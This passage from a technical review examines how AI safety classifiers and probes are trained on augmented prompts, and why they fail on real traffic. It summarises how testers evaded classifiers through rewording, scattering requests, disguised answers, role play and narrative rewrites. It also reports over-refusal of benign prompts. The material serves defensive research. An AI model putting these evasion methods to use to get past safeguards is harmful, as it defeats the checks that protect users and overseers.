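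Prompts that attackers reword can also lose their harmful meaning. Anthropic paid outside testers to get detailed answers to ten dangerous questions, and later ran a random sample of their prompts on a version of Claude without safety training. Even that model gave a sufficiently detailed harmful answer only about 16% of the time. Sharma and colleagues think this is because testers had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers. A developer who labels every prompt from a red-teaming exercise "harmful" may therefore mislabel many of them.

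For its automated tests, Anthropic gave each transformed prompt to a model without safety training and kept the prompt only if the answer was similar to the one the original prompt got. This check compares the prompts' effects rather than their wording, so it would also discard a prompt that was still harmful but too garbled for the model to understand.

### The 2026 classifiers and the choice of a safety margin

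*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor to the original Constitutional Classifiers system. A low-compute probe on the model's activations screens every conversation and sends suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, ending on 1 January 2026, the new system flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents this as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%.

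The paper's own comparison suggests that the new design had a much smaller effect. A system of the older type, built with new rules and cut-offs, refused only 0.073% of production traffic, compared with 0.05% for the final design. Two intermediate designs refused less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The 0.05% includes every flagged query, some of which may have been real attempts to get dangerous information.

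A system's design can lower its refusal rate even if its training prompts are no better. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, roughly 110 times the share that the system finally flagged. If unrealistic training prompts made the probe flag too many harmless requests, the second stage could correct most of these mistakes before users noticed. A probe did flag more benign scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

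The paper also offers a rare comparison of public chat logs with a company's own traffic. The researchers set the older design and one intermediate design to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On production traffic, the older design refused 0.073% and the intermediate design 0.038%. WildChat therefore gave the right order of magnitude but overestimated the refusal rate by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6.

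Despite the older design's wide training coverage, testers got past it by scattering a request through unrelated material or by having the model disguise its answer. In response, the researchers had an existing classifier, with no special training, read each answer together with its prompt. They also suggest, but did not test, that classifiers could be improved with data "more representative of production traffic" or with synthetic examples near the boundary between allowed and restricted requests.

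A later case shows how strongly policy affects these rates. Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked and passed to a less capable model. It had given Fable 5 a larger "safety margin" than earlier models, meaning that its classifiers blocked more requests that were probably harmless. The company then rewrote the constitution with detailed exceptions for benign uses, generated new training data from it and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut diverted biology queries by about 85% in the company's tests, but gives no figure for harmful requests missed before or after. The drop reflects both a change in what the company wanted to block and better training data for blocking it.

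### Long prompts at Google DeepMind

Markov and colleagues noticed that production prompts were longer than public ones. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, measured how much a difference in length can worsen a probe's performance. They trained probes mostly on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens. The benign training data included real user traffic with personal details removed, and the benign test data came from a different Google product.

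The table compares a standard attention probe, which learns which tokens to weight most, with three alternatives.

| Error | Attention probe | Same probe, also trained on long prompts | New probe design | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 10.0% | 9.4% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 87.9% | 1.3% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 35.9% | 29.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
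| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 3.3% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as narratives missed | 43.4% | 35.5% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Short benign prompts flagged | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Long benign prompts flagged | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

The standard probe failed on long prompts because it averages evidence over the whole text, so a harmful request of 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 tokens gets about 0.01% of the weight. Training on long prompts fixed this but cost 22 times as much. The new design gets nearly the same result from short training prompts by averaging over windows of ten tokens and using the highest average. Relying on the highest scores can easily cause too many false alarms, since a longer prompt offers more chances for one. One probe that relied on the highest-scoring tokens flagged 82% of long benign prompts.

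Changing either the training data or the probe design could therefore remedy drift in length, but neither solved the problem of rewording. Adding known jailbreaks to short attacks made the attacks easier for most of these probes to catch, while rewriting attacks as narratives made them much harder to catch. The probes had not been trained on either kind of attack. Rewriting can make a request harmless, so the researchers used a model to check that each narrative still got a harmful answer. This makes false labels a less likely explanation for the misses. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation needs both a suitable design and varied training data.

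They also excluded 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks from the test, because the same requests appeared in the short training data.

These findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini, but the error rates were not measured in that deployment. The long prompts were artificial, made by surrounding short requests with public code. The study covers only cyberattacks, and the margins of error are wide. The researchers chose each probe's cut-off by weighting false alarms on ordinary benign prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks, so a company that weighs these errors differently could prefer a different probe.

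### Repairing a role-play shortcut at Sangfor

The most direct evidence for augmenting both harmful and benign prompts comes from a guardrail that Sangfor sells to businesses. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company updates the guardrail when a new type of attack gets past it in live traffic. In March 2026, the deployed model caught 97.4% of harmful role-play prompts but also blocked 66.9% of benign ones. It had apparently learned to treat role play itself as a sign of harm.

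To correct such a fault, a language model derives rules for rewriting prompts in the new style from at least 30 examples. The system applies these rules to roughly equal numbers of harmful and benign seed prompts, and each rewritten prompt keeps its seed's label. Between 20% and 30% of the benign prompts must resemble harmful ones. Another model then checks every label against instructions written for that type of attack. This produces about 4,000 examples. The system keeps those that the deployed model misclassifies or classifies with low confidence, plus some of the rest.

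After the role-play update, the guardrail caught 97.7% of harmful role-play prompts and blocked 1.7% of benign ones. Four earlier updates for other threats had raised the F1 score on role play only from 84.1% to 87.3%. Training on the role-play examples raised it to 93.5%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 98.4%. Ming and colleagues did not try rewriting only the harmful seeds, so the experiment does not prove that rewriting the benign seeds too was essential. It does show that a model can still detect harmful role play after it stops treating role play itself as harmful.

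The updates also improved performance beyond the wording used by Sangfor's own customers. F1 on three sets of attacks reproduced from published research rose from 71–82% to 92–97%. Over the six updates, score changes on six general safety benchmarks ranged from −0.2 to +3.0 points.

From April to June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without engineers taking over. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data. The models that generate the examples are weak in such languages, so the augmented prompts were poor and two rounds of training failed.

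Sangfor also monitors traffic for topics missing from its training data. For each conversation x, it finds the ten most similar training examples and calculates

s(x) = average of (1 − similarity to each of the ten).

The cut-off is the score that only 1% of the training examples exceed when the same formula compares them with one another. Even traffic identical to the training data would therefore produce about 10,000 alerts per million conversations. The system groups similar alerts and shows staff only groups of at least 30. Staff then decide whether each group reflects a new harm, a harmless change in what customers discuss, or noise.

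Monitors that watch for changes in a classifier's scores also need realistic data. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested one that detected 86.8% of the simulated shifts, but false alarms became 5.4 times as common on varied production traffic unless Leong recalibrated the monitor on representative samples.

### What outsiders can check

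OpenAI could not share its production test set for privacy and legal reasons, and other companies face similar limits. As a result, outsiders cannot relabel the flagged prompts, compare them with the training data or check whether a sample was typical.

Missed attacks are hard to count, even for the company running the classifier, because random samples of its traffic contain so few. Reported miss rates therefore usually come from red-teaming or a selected sample. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a defence for AI agents and reports that, in production, the defence wrongly blocks less than 1% of requests and wrongly allows less than 2%. The reliability of those figures depends on how the developers found the errors.

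A classifier that scores well on a balanced test set can also perform much worse in real traffic. Sangfor's updated guardrail has a 1.7% false-alarm rate. If one role-play prompt in 1,000 were harmful, only 5% of the role-play prompts it blocked would be harmful.

Outsiders can test the classifiers that companies release. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* reports that Qwen3Guard-8B lost 57 points of accuracy on newly written prompts. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points on the same prompts, so their difficulty probably doesn't explain all of Qwen3Guard's drop. The researchers suspect that Qwen3Guard was fitted too closely to public benchmarks, or that its training data included some of the test prompts. Checking the second possibility would require access to that data.

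## Tests of methods for correcting drift

A developer who finds drift can delete suspect prompts, add benign counterparts, generate better prompts, use fewer generated prompts, or give them less weight. Most of these corrections address only one kind of drift, and a few make another kind worse. Some of the tests used safety data, while others used product reviews or photographs.

### Filtering with a classifier trained on the seeds

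BoostAug, a filter Yang and Li published in 2022, removes new texts that have high perplexity, receive a low-confidence prediction or appear to have changed class. All three checks use a classifier trained on the seeds. To keep the classifier from scoring rewordings of its own training texts, BoostAug splits the seeds into several parts. It trains the classifier on all but two parts, uses one of those two to select the best version of the classifier, and augments the other. It repeats this until it has augmented every part.

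The filter improved accuracy on reviews. A language model called DeBERTa classified 95.1% of film reviews correctly without augmentation, 94.1% after training with random word edits, and 96.1% after training with the filtered edits. On laptop reviews, the figures were 83.3%, 81.0% and 84.6%. Training the filter on all the seeds at once, instead of splitting them, lowered film-review accuracy to 94.2%. On three of four datasets, removing the label check reduced DeBERTa's accuracy more than removing either of the other two checks.

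The test reviews came from the same collections as the seeds, which favours any filter that keeps new texts close to the seeds. Attackers' prompts may be much further from the seeds. Suppose a developer rewords 1,000 harmful prompts in a dialect, all of them stay harmful, and the classifier recognises 600. If the same classifier checks the labels, it keeps those 600 and deletes the 400 that would have been the most useful for training. Sangfor's update system avoids this by using a separate model to check the labels.

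Perplexity and similarity thresholds are also hard to set. Yang and Li found no single perplexity cut-off that worked best on every dataset. A minimum similarity to the seed removes prompts that are off topic, but it would keep the ibuprofen question with codeine substituted.

### Adding benign counterparts

The natural way to correct shortcuts is to make harmful and benign prompts similar in style. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) tested this with WildJailbreak, the dataset that *INSEP* used for comparison. It has four parts: plain harmful requests, plain benign requests that resemble them, jailbreak versions of the harmful requests, and benign prompts written in the style of jailbreaks. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on general instructions plus different combinations of these parts.

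| Safety data added | Plain harmful requests answered | Jailbreaks that worked | Jailbreak-style benign prompts refused | XSTest benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 0.8% | 8.4% |
| All four parts | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.8% |
| Both harmful parts | 5.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% | 10.0% |
| Both plain parts | 1.9% | 57.5% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Both jailbreak-style parts | 20.8% | 2.5% | 2.8% | 6.8% |

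The model refused 136 of 250 benign prompts that looked like jailbreaks when it was trained without the benign parts of the data, but only four when they were included. This is the clearest evidence on safety data that matched benign prompts remove a shortcut, here refusing prompts because they look like jailbreaks. Including them let through only slightly more real jailbreaks. Refusals on XSTest hardly changed because its prompts are plain questions, so a developer who measured over-refusal only on XSTest would have missed the problem. The test prompts came from the same generator as the training prompts, so the benefit for real users' role play could be smaller.

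*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, applies the idea on a larger scale to threats against AI agents, such as prompt injection and data theft. For each of 160 kinds of risky prompt, 74 open models write pairs of similarly worded prompts, one risky and one benign. Another model labels every prompt, and the program discards those whose label differs from the intended one. It then translates both classes into Chinese and other languages, relabels the translations, and has a larger model check everything that remains. The program removes near-duplicates only within each class, because removing them across classes would break up the pairs.

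The largest version had an F1 score of 97.0% on the team's own benchmark and 91.3% on prompts adapted from five other datasets. Almost all of the drop came from false alarms. The published precision and recall imply that it flagged about 4% of benign prompts on the first benchmark and 33% on the second. The benign prompts from other sources may be harder, but pairs that share one pipeline's style can also teach a classifier to separate harmful from benign prompts in that style without preparing it for others. None of the team's comparisons removed the pairing, so the results don't show how much the pairs contributed.

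### Steering the generator and selecting its output

Some developers try to control where new prompts land in the embedding space. Rad, Purpura and colleagues (2025), in *GRAID*, describe a two-stage method from the US bank Capital One. The first stage adds up the embeddings of all the tokens in a seed prompt to get a target vector **t**. A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B then receives this vector and the name of the class, and writes a prompt. Its training loss is

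prediction error + 3 · (distance from **t** to the output's tokens, counting the nearest most).

A sum of embeddings doesn't record word order, so the model cannot copy the seed exactly. It writes a new prompt from roughly the same material.

In the second stage, another model rewrites the prompts. Each rewritten prompt has to be far enough from the original in the embedding space, and a third model checks that it keeps the label and makes one of the requested changes. If a rewritten prompt fails, the third model generates an explanation and the rewriting model tries again.

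The researchers started with 600 examples per class. The first stage added 600 and the second added 1,200. They trained two classifiers on versions of two safety datasets, and also tried second-stage output that had not gone through the checks. The table shows F1 averaged over the classes.

| Training data | BeaverTails, ModernBERT | BeaverTails, RoBERTa | WildGuard, ModernBERT | WildGuard, RoBERTa |
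|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds only | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| First stage added | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Both stages, checked | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Both stages, unchecked | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

The last two rows give the most useful comparison because they use the same amount of data. Checking raised F1 by 0.01 to 0.05. Without checking, 1,200 extra examples per class brought no average improvement over the first stage. The gain over the seeds is harder to interpret because the enlarged sets were two to four times as big and the researchers did not compare them with plain copies of the seeds.

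The checks seem to have encouraged drift in style. Accepted rewrites of BeaverTails prompts averaged 25.9 words per sentence, compared with 14.5 in the originals, and their reading level rose from about third grade to ninth grade. Rejected rewrites had changed less, averaging 17.9 words per sentence. The requirement that rewrites differ from the originals probably contributes to this drift. Longer and more complex text could be a fault when training a classifier that will read hurried messages from real users, though Rad and colleagues count it as an advantage.

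Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained a paraphraser that also selects for distance. The training data contain five paraphrases of each sentence, and they trained the model to favor the paraphrase farthest from the original over the nearest one. When paraphrasing a new dataset, they kept only the most distant candidates. They also scored the original examples by how informative each was, dropped the least informative and paraphrased only the most informative.

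In some tests, much of the benefit comes from that selection of originals. On sentences from medical abstracts, a T5 model improved from 79.0% to 81.6% when the researchers selected examples without paraphrasing any, and to 82.2% with the paraphrases. In three of six such comparisons, selection alone produced more than 80% of the gain. The paraphrases contributed much more in a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where accuracy rose from 50.1% to 53.2% with selection alone and to 63.9% with the paraphrases.

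A language model judged 97% of the paraphrases valid, but none of the 12 datasets concerned safety. Selecting paraphrases of harmful requests by distance could favour mislabelled ones. Suppose 3% of candidates lose their harmful meaning and these are always the farthest from the seed. A program that keeps the farthest of five candidates would then keep a mislabelled one 14% of the time. Checking labels before ranking by distance would avoid this if the check is reliable.

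### Starting from real conversations

Better seeds can correct drift that filtering the new prompts cannot. WildTeaming, the method used to build WildJailbreak, takes its jailbreak tactics from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of chatbot conversations. Jiang and colleagues began with prompts that OpenAI's moderation system had flagged and kept 16,850 that got a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model. They identified 35 tactics by hand in about 200 prompts. GPT-4 then separated each prompt into its underlying request and its tactics, which yielded about 105,000 uses of tactics, grouped into 5,700 clusters.

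The program combines two to seven of these tactics at random, and a language model applies them to a plain harmful request to create a new prompt. Two filters discard versions that are off topic or no longer harmful in meaning.

The real prompts contained an average of 6.3 tactics, compared with 1.8 in a sample from HH-RLHF. This suggests that older training sets lacked many of the tactics attackers use. But the collection procedure removed simple requests that the model already refused, so 6.3 overstates how elaborate typical harmful prompts are. It also left out prompts that the moderation system missed.

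The method therefore takes only its tactics from real prompts. GPT-4 wrote the underlying requests, and the method combines tactics at random, regardless of which ones people actually use together. A two-sample test would measure how much the resulting prompts differ from the 16,850 originals. The tactics also date from 2024 or earlier, so some may be out of date.

### Privacy limits

Public logs are convenient partly because a company's own conversations with users are private. Users may have agreed to use the service but not to let the company train on their messages, and messages about rare harms such as self-harm are among the most sensitive. If a company uses only conversations from users who gave permission, those users may differ from the rest.

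Removing names and addresses helps protect privacy, but details that identify people can also determine the label. In the ibuprofen question, changing the patient's age from 6 to 36 protects a child's identity and changes the right answer. A reviewer would have to check the label again after any such edit.

Extracting tactics instead of copying messages reduces the exposure of private text but doesn't eliminate it. In WildTeaming, GPT-4 saved an excerpt from the original prompt for each tactic, so anyone using this method on private logs would need to rewrite or delete the excerpts. Sending the logs to another company's model would also disclose them to that company. A generator given real messages as examples can repeat parts of them, which is a reason to compare its output with those messages and remove close matches.

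The safest way to use permitted prompts is to keep a few hundred inside the company for testing, weighting and setting cut-offs. The company can then improve its dataset without releasing them.

### Having the model write its own safety data

Fine-tuning a model on harmless tasks, such as mathematics, can weaken its refusals. Mixing in the model's original safety data would help, but most developers don't publish it. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) have the model reconstruct similar data by writing safety-related prompts and answering them. They use a guard model to find unsafe answers, replace those with safe ones, and make the resulting data 10% of the fine-tuning data.

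Across five tasks, Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 6.3% of test prompts when fine-tuned without safety data and 0.6% when fine-tuned with safety data it wrote itself. Aegis, a public safety dataset, lowered the 6.3% rate to 3.6%. BeaverTails raised it to 31.6%, which the researchers attribute to noisy, unverified examples. For OLMo 2, whose original safety data is public, the rate was 0.5% with self-written data and 0.6% with the original data. The self-written prompts also resembled the originals more closely than prompts from three public datasets did, with a MAUVE score of 0.46 against 0.25 to 0.32.

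That comparison measures closeness to a developer's safety data, not to users. A model can faithfully reproduce prompts that were unrealistic to begin with.

*GR-SAP* also shows that filtering prompts can do little on safety data. The table adds the three prompt filters one at a time. The last two rows compare alternative ways of handling unsafe answers after all three filters have been applied.

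| Processing of Llama 3's self-written data | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 5.91% |
| Very high and very low perplexity removed | 5.72% |
| Near-duplicates also removed | 6.24% |
| Off-topic prompts also removed | 5.99% |
| Examples with unsafe answers removed | 4.99% |
| Unsafe answers rewritten | 0.58% |

Almost all of the improvement came from correcting the answers, so the main problem for this model was wrong target answers rather than odd prompts. Deleting the difficult examples would have wasted them. None of the steps made much difference for OLMo 2, which was already safer.

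Rewriting answers can itself cause label drift. In one example that Fang and colleagues classify as a failure, Llama 3 agrees to describe a murder scene for a crime novel. Many developers would consider that request benign, and a model trained to refuse it may also refuse other requests for fiction. The experiments measured harmful answers and task accuracy but not over-refusal, so they would not detect this problem.

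### Using fewer augmented prompts, or stopping early

Reducing the share of augmented prompts limits drift of every kind, but it also limits what the model can learn from them. Fang and colleagues varied the share of self-written safety data from zero to 30%. Llama 3 fine-tuned on school mathematics gave harmful answers to 0.9% of WildJailbreak's test prompts when the share was 10%, and to 8.1% when it was 30%. OLMo 2 also tended to do worse as the share approached 30%.

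The researchers suggest that too much generated data causes drift. Another possibility is that the useful examples ran out. Their method is designed so that rewritten answers make up half of the safety data, but fewer than 10% of the model's original answers were unsafe. A larger share might therefore have contained proportionally more easy examples. In either case, the 10% result for this task is not a general limit.

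A developer can also use augmentation early in training and finish on clean data. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues tested this on photographs. Turning every training image upside down throughout training lowered accuracy by almost 50%, but doing so for only the first third of training made the final accuracy slightly higher than without any augmentation. For each augmentation, they tried several stopping points and reported the best one, which was not always near the end of training. Reporting the best one makes the gains look somewhat larger than a developer should expect.

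Recovery from drift does not explain all of the benefit. If a program flips every image in the same way, the normal images are new to the model after the switch, which accounts for part of the gain. That part would be smaller for a safety dataset that keeps the original prompts throughout training. A risk specific to refusal training is that a long final phase on plain prompts might undo what the unusual prompts taught, since fine-tuning on mathematics can weaken refusals. A short final phase that includes refusals seems safer, but the experiments on photographs can't show whether it is.

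### Giving realistic prompts more weight

Weighting keeps every prompt but lets some count for more. *RAG-VisualRec* (2025), which generates film descriptions for a recommendation system, trains a logistic classifier to distinguish human from synthetic text. If the classifier sees equal numbers of both and gives a text probability p of being real, its estimated density ratio is

w = p / (1 − p).

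This ratio is how many times more common such a prompt is among real prompts than among synthetic ones. A prompt judged 20% likely to be real gets a weight of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and one judged 80% likely gets a weight of 4. If the classifier is trained on ten synthetic prompts for every real one, the developer has to multiply every weight by 10.

If, with balanced samples, 80 of 100 augmented prompts get a weight of 0.25 and the other 20 get a weight of 4, those 20 contribute 80% of the augmented prompts' total weight.

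| Prompts | Weight | Sum of weights | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.25 | 20 | 5 |
| 20 | 4 | 80 | 320 |
| 100 in total | | 100 | 325 |

The effective sample size is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights, or 100²/325, which is about 31. An average over these 100 weighted prompts is about as noisy as one over 31 equally weighted prompts. *RAG-VisualRec* clips extreme weights to keep training stable. If the developer in this example clips weights at 2, the effective size rises to about 42, but some of the drift returns because the realistic prompts' share of the total weight falls from 80% to 67%.

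Weights can correct proportions, but they cannot add missing content, such as a topic that no seed covers. When a classifier separates the two sets almost perfectly, most augmented prompts get weights near zero and a few get most of the total weight.

Most real prompts are benign, so a classifier trained on harmful and benign prompts together may learn that harmful prompts look synthetic and give them almost no weight. Estimating the ratio separately for each class prevents this. Weights based on wording also don't account for false labels, so a mislabelled prompt gets more weight if it sounds natural.

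Kuo, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM-Generated Data Are Equal*, use weights for that second problem. They train one classifier on 200 to 400 real examples and another on the generated ones. The weight of prompt x with label y is

w = P_real(y | x) / P_generated(y | x).

If the first classifier gives the label "harmful" a probability of 0.2 and the second gives it 0.8, the weight is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. A second version of the method instead divides by the current model's probability, which changes during training.

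The reported results are better than those of ordinary training on several text classification tasks, none about safety. Without the correction, training on over 3,000 generated examples gave worse models than training on a few hundred real ones on two of three tasks. The derivation assumes that generated and real inputs already have about the same distribution, so the weights correct for differences in labels but not in wording. The classifier trained on real examples can also be wrong about unfamiliar attacks, in which case it gives them too little weight. Filtering by predicted label has a more severe form of this problem, because it removes such prompts from the training set.

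### Domain-adversarial training

A model can also learn to ignore the differences between augmented and real prompts through domain-adversarial training. A shared part of the model turns each prompt into features. A label classifier uses these features to predict "harmful" or "benign", and a source classifier uses them to predict "augmented" or "real". The real prompts need no safety labels.

At each step, the source classifier learns to identify the source more accurately. The shared part and the label classifier minimise

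label loss − λ · source loss,

so the shared part improves by helping the label classifier and confusing the source classifier. Suppose a feature responds to formal wording. Reducing the label loss would raise its weight by 0.3, and reducing the source loss would raise it by 0.5. With λ = 0.4, the shared part raises the weight by only 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.1. With λ = 1, it lowers the weight by 0.2.

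Training a classifier so that its features have the same distribution on augmented and real prompts can weaken shortcuts based on a generator's style, but it does not correct false labels. It also fails if the two sets have different shares of harmful prompts. Suppose half of the augmented prompts and 1% of the real ones are harmful. If the features have the same distribution in both sets, the classifier must flag the same share of each, and whatever that share is, the two error rates add up to at least 49 percentage points. A developer can reduce the problem by choosing real prompts with a similar share of harmful ones, but that requires at least rough labels.

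OpenAI's tests are consistent with a limited role for the method, since it helped much more before the company had labelled production data than afterwards. Fomin's mixed results from removing information about the source are another reason for caution.

### An order of steps for a small dataset

Suppose a company wants to train a classifier to detect one rare harm. It has 200 harmful seed prompts and permission to use 900 real prompts internally, of which staff have labelled 150 harmful and 750 benign. The following steps put label checks before any correction that depends on the labels.

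| Step | In this example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Divide the real prompts | Three groups of 300, each with 50 harmful prompts: one for training, one for choosing settings, one for the final test | Safety tests show that familiar test data inflate scores |
| 2. Write benign counterparts | 200 benign prompts that match the harmful seeds in form, for 400 seeds in all | Tested on safety data by Jiang and colleagues |
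| 3. Reword both classes in the same ways | Three versions of each seed, always starting from the seed: 1,200 new prompts | Used on safety data, but no test isolates it |
| 4. Check every label with a different model, and audit a sample by hand | If 90 harmful and 30 benign versions fail, keep 510 of each class | Automatic checks tested on safety data in *GRAID* |
| 5. Compare new and real prompts within each class, then weight the new ones | Clip large weights and calculate the effective sample size | Comparison tested on safety data; weighting borrowed from other text |
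| 6. Try several augmented shares | Add 233, 700 or all 1,020 new prompts to the 400 seeds and 300 real prompts, for shares of 25%, 50% and 59% | Tested on safety data, but for preserving refusals |
| 7. Finish briefly on seeds and real prompts | Compare the result with a model that skips this step | Borrowed from photographs |
| 8. Set the cut-off on the second group of real prompts | Allow at most 5 false alarms on 250 benign prompts, or 2% | Used for deployed classifiers |

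Step 5 may show that weighting is not worthwhile. If the new prompts lose as much effective size as in the earlier example, 1,020 of them would count as about 314, fewer than the 400 seeds. Improving the rewording would then help more than weighting. The weights for harmful prompts will be rough regardless, because they depend on only 50 real examples.

The company should also train a model on unaltered copies of the seeds and real prompts, matched in number and class balance to the augmented set. If this model does as well on the second group of real prompts as the one trained on the augmented set, the rewordings have added no measurable benefit. The final test can detect only large differences. A classifier that misses 10 of the 50 harmful prompts has a miss rate of 20%, with a standard error of almost 6 percentage points.
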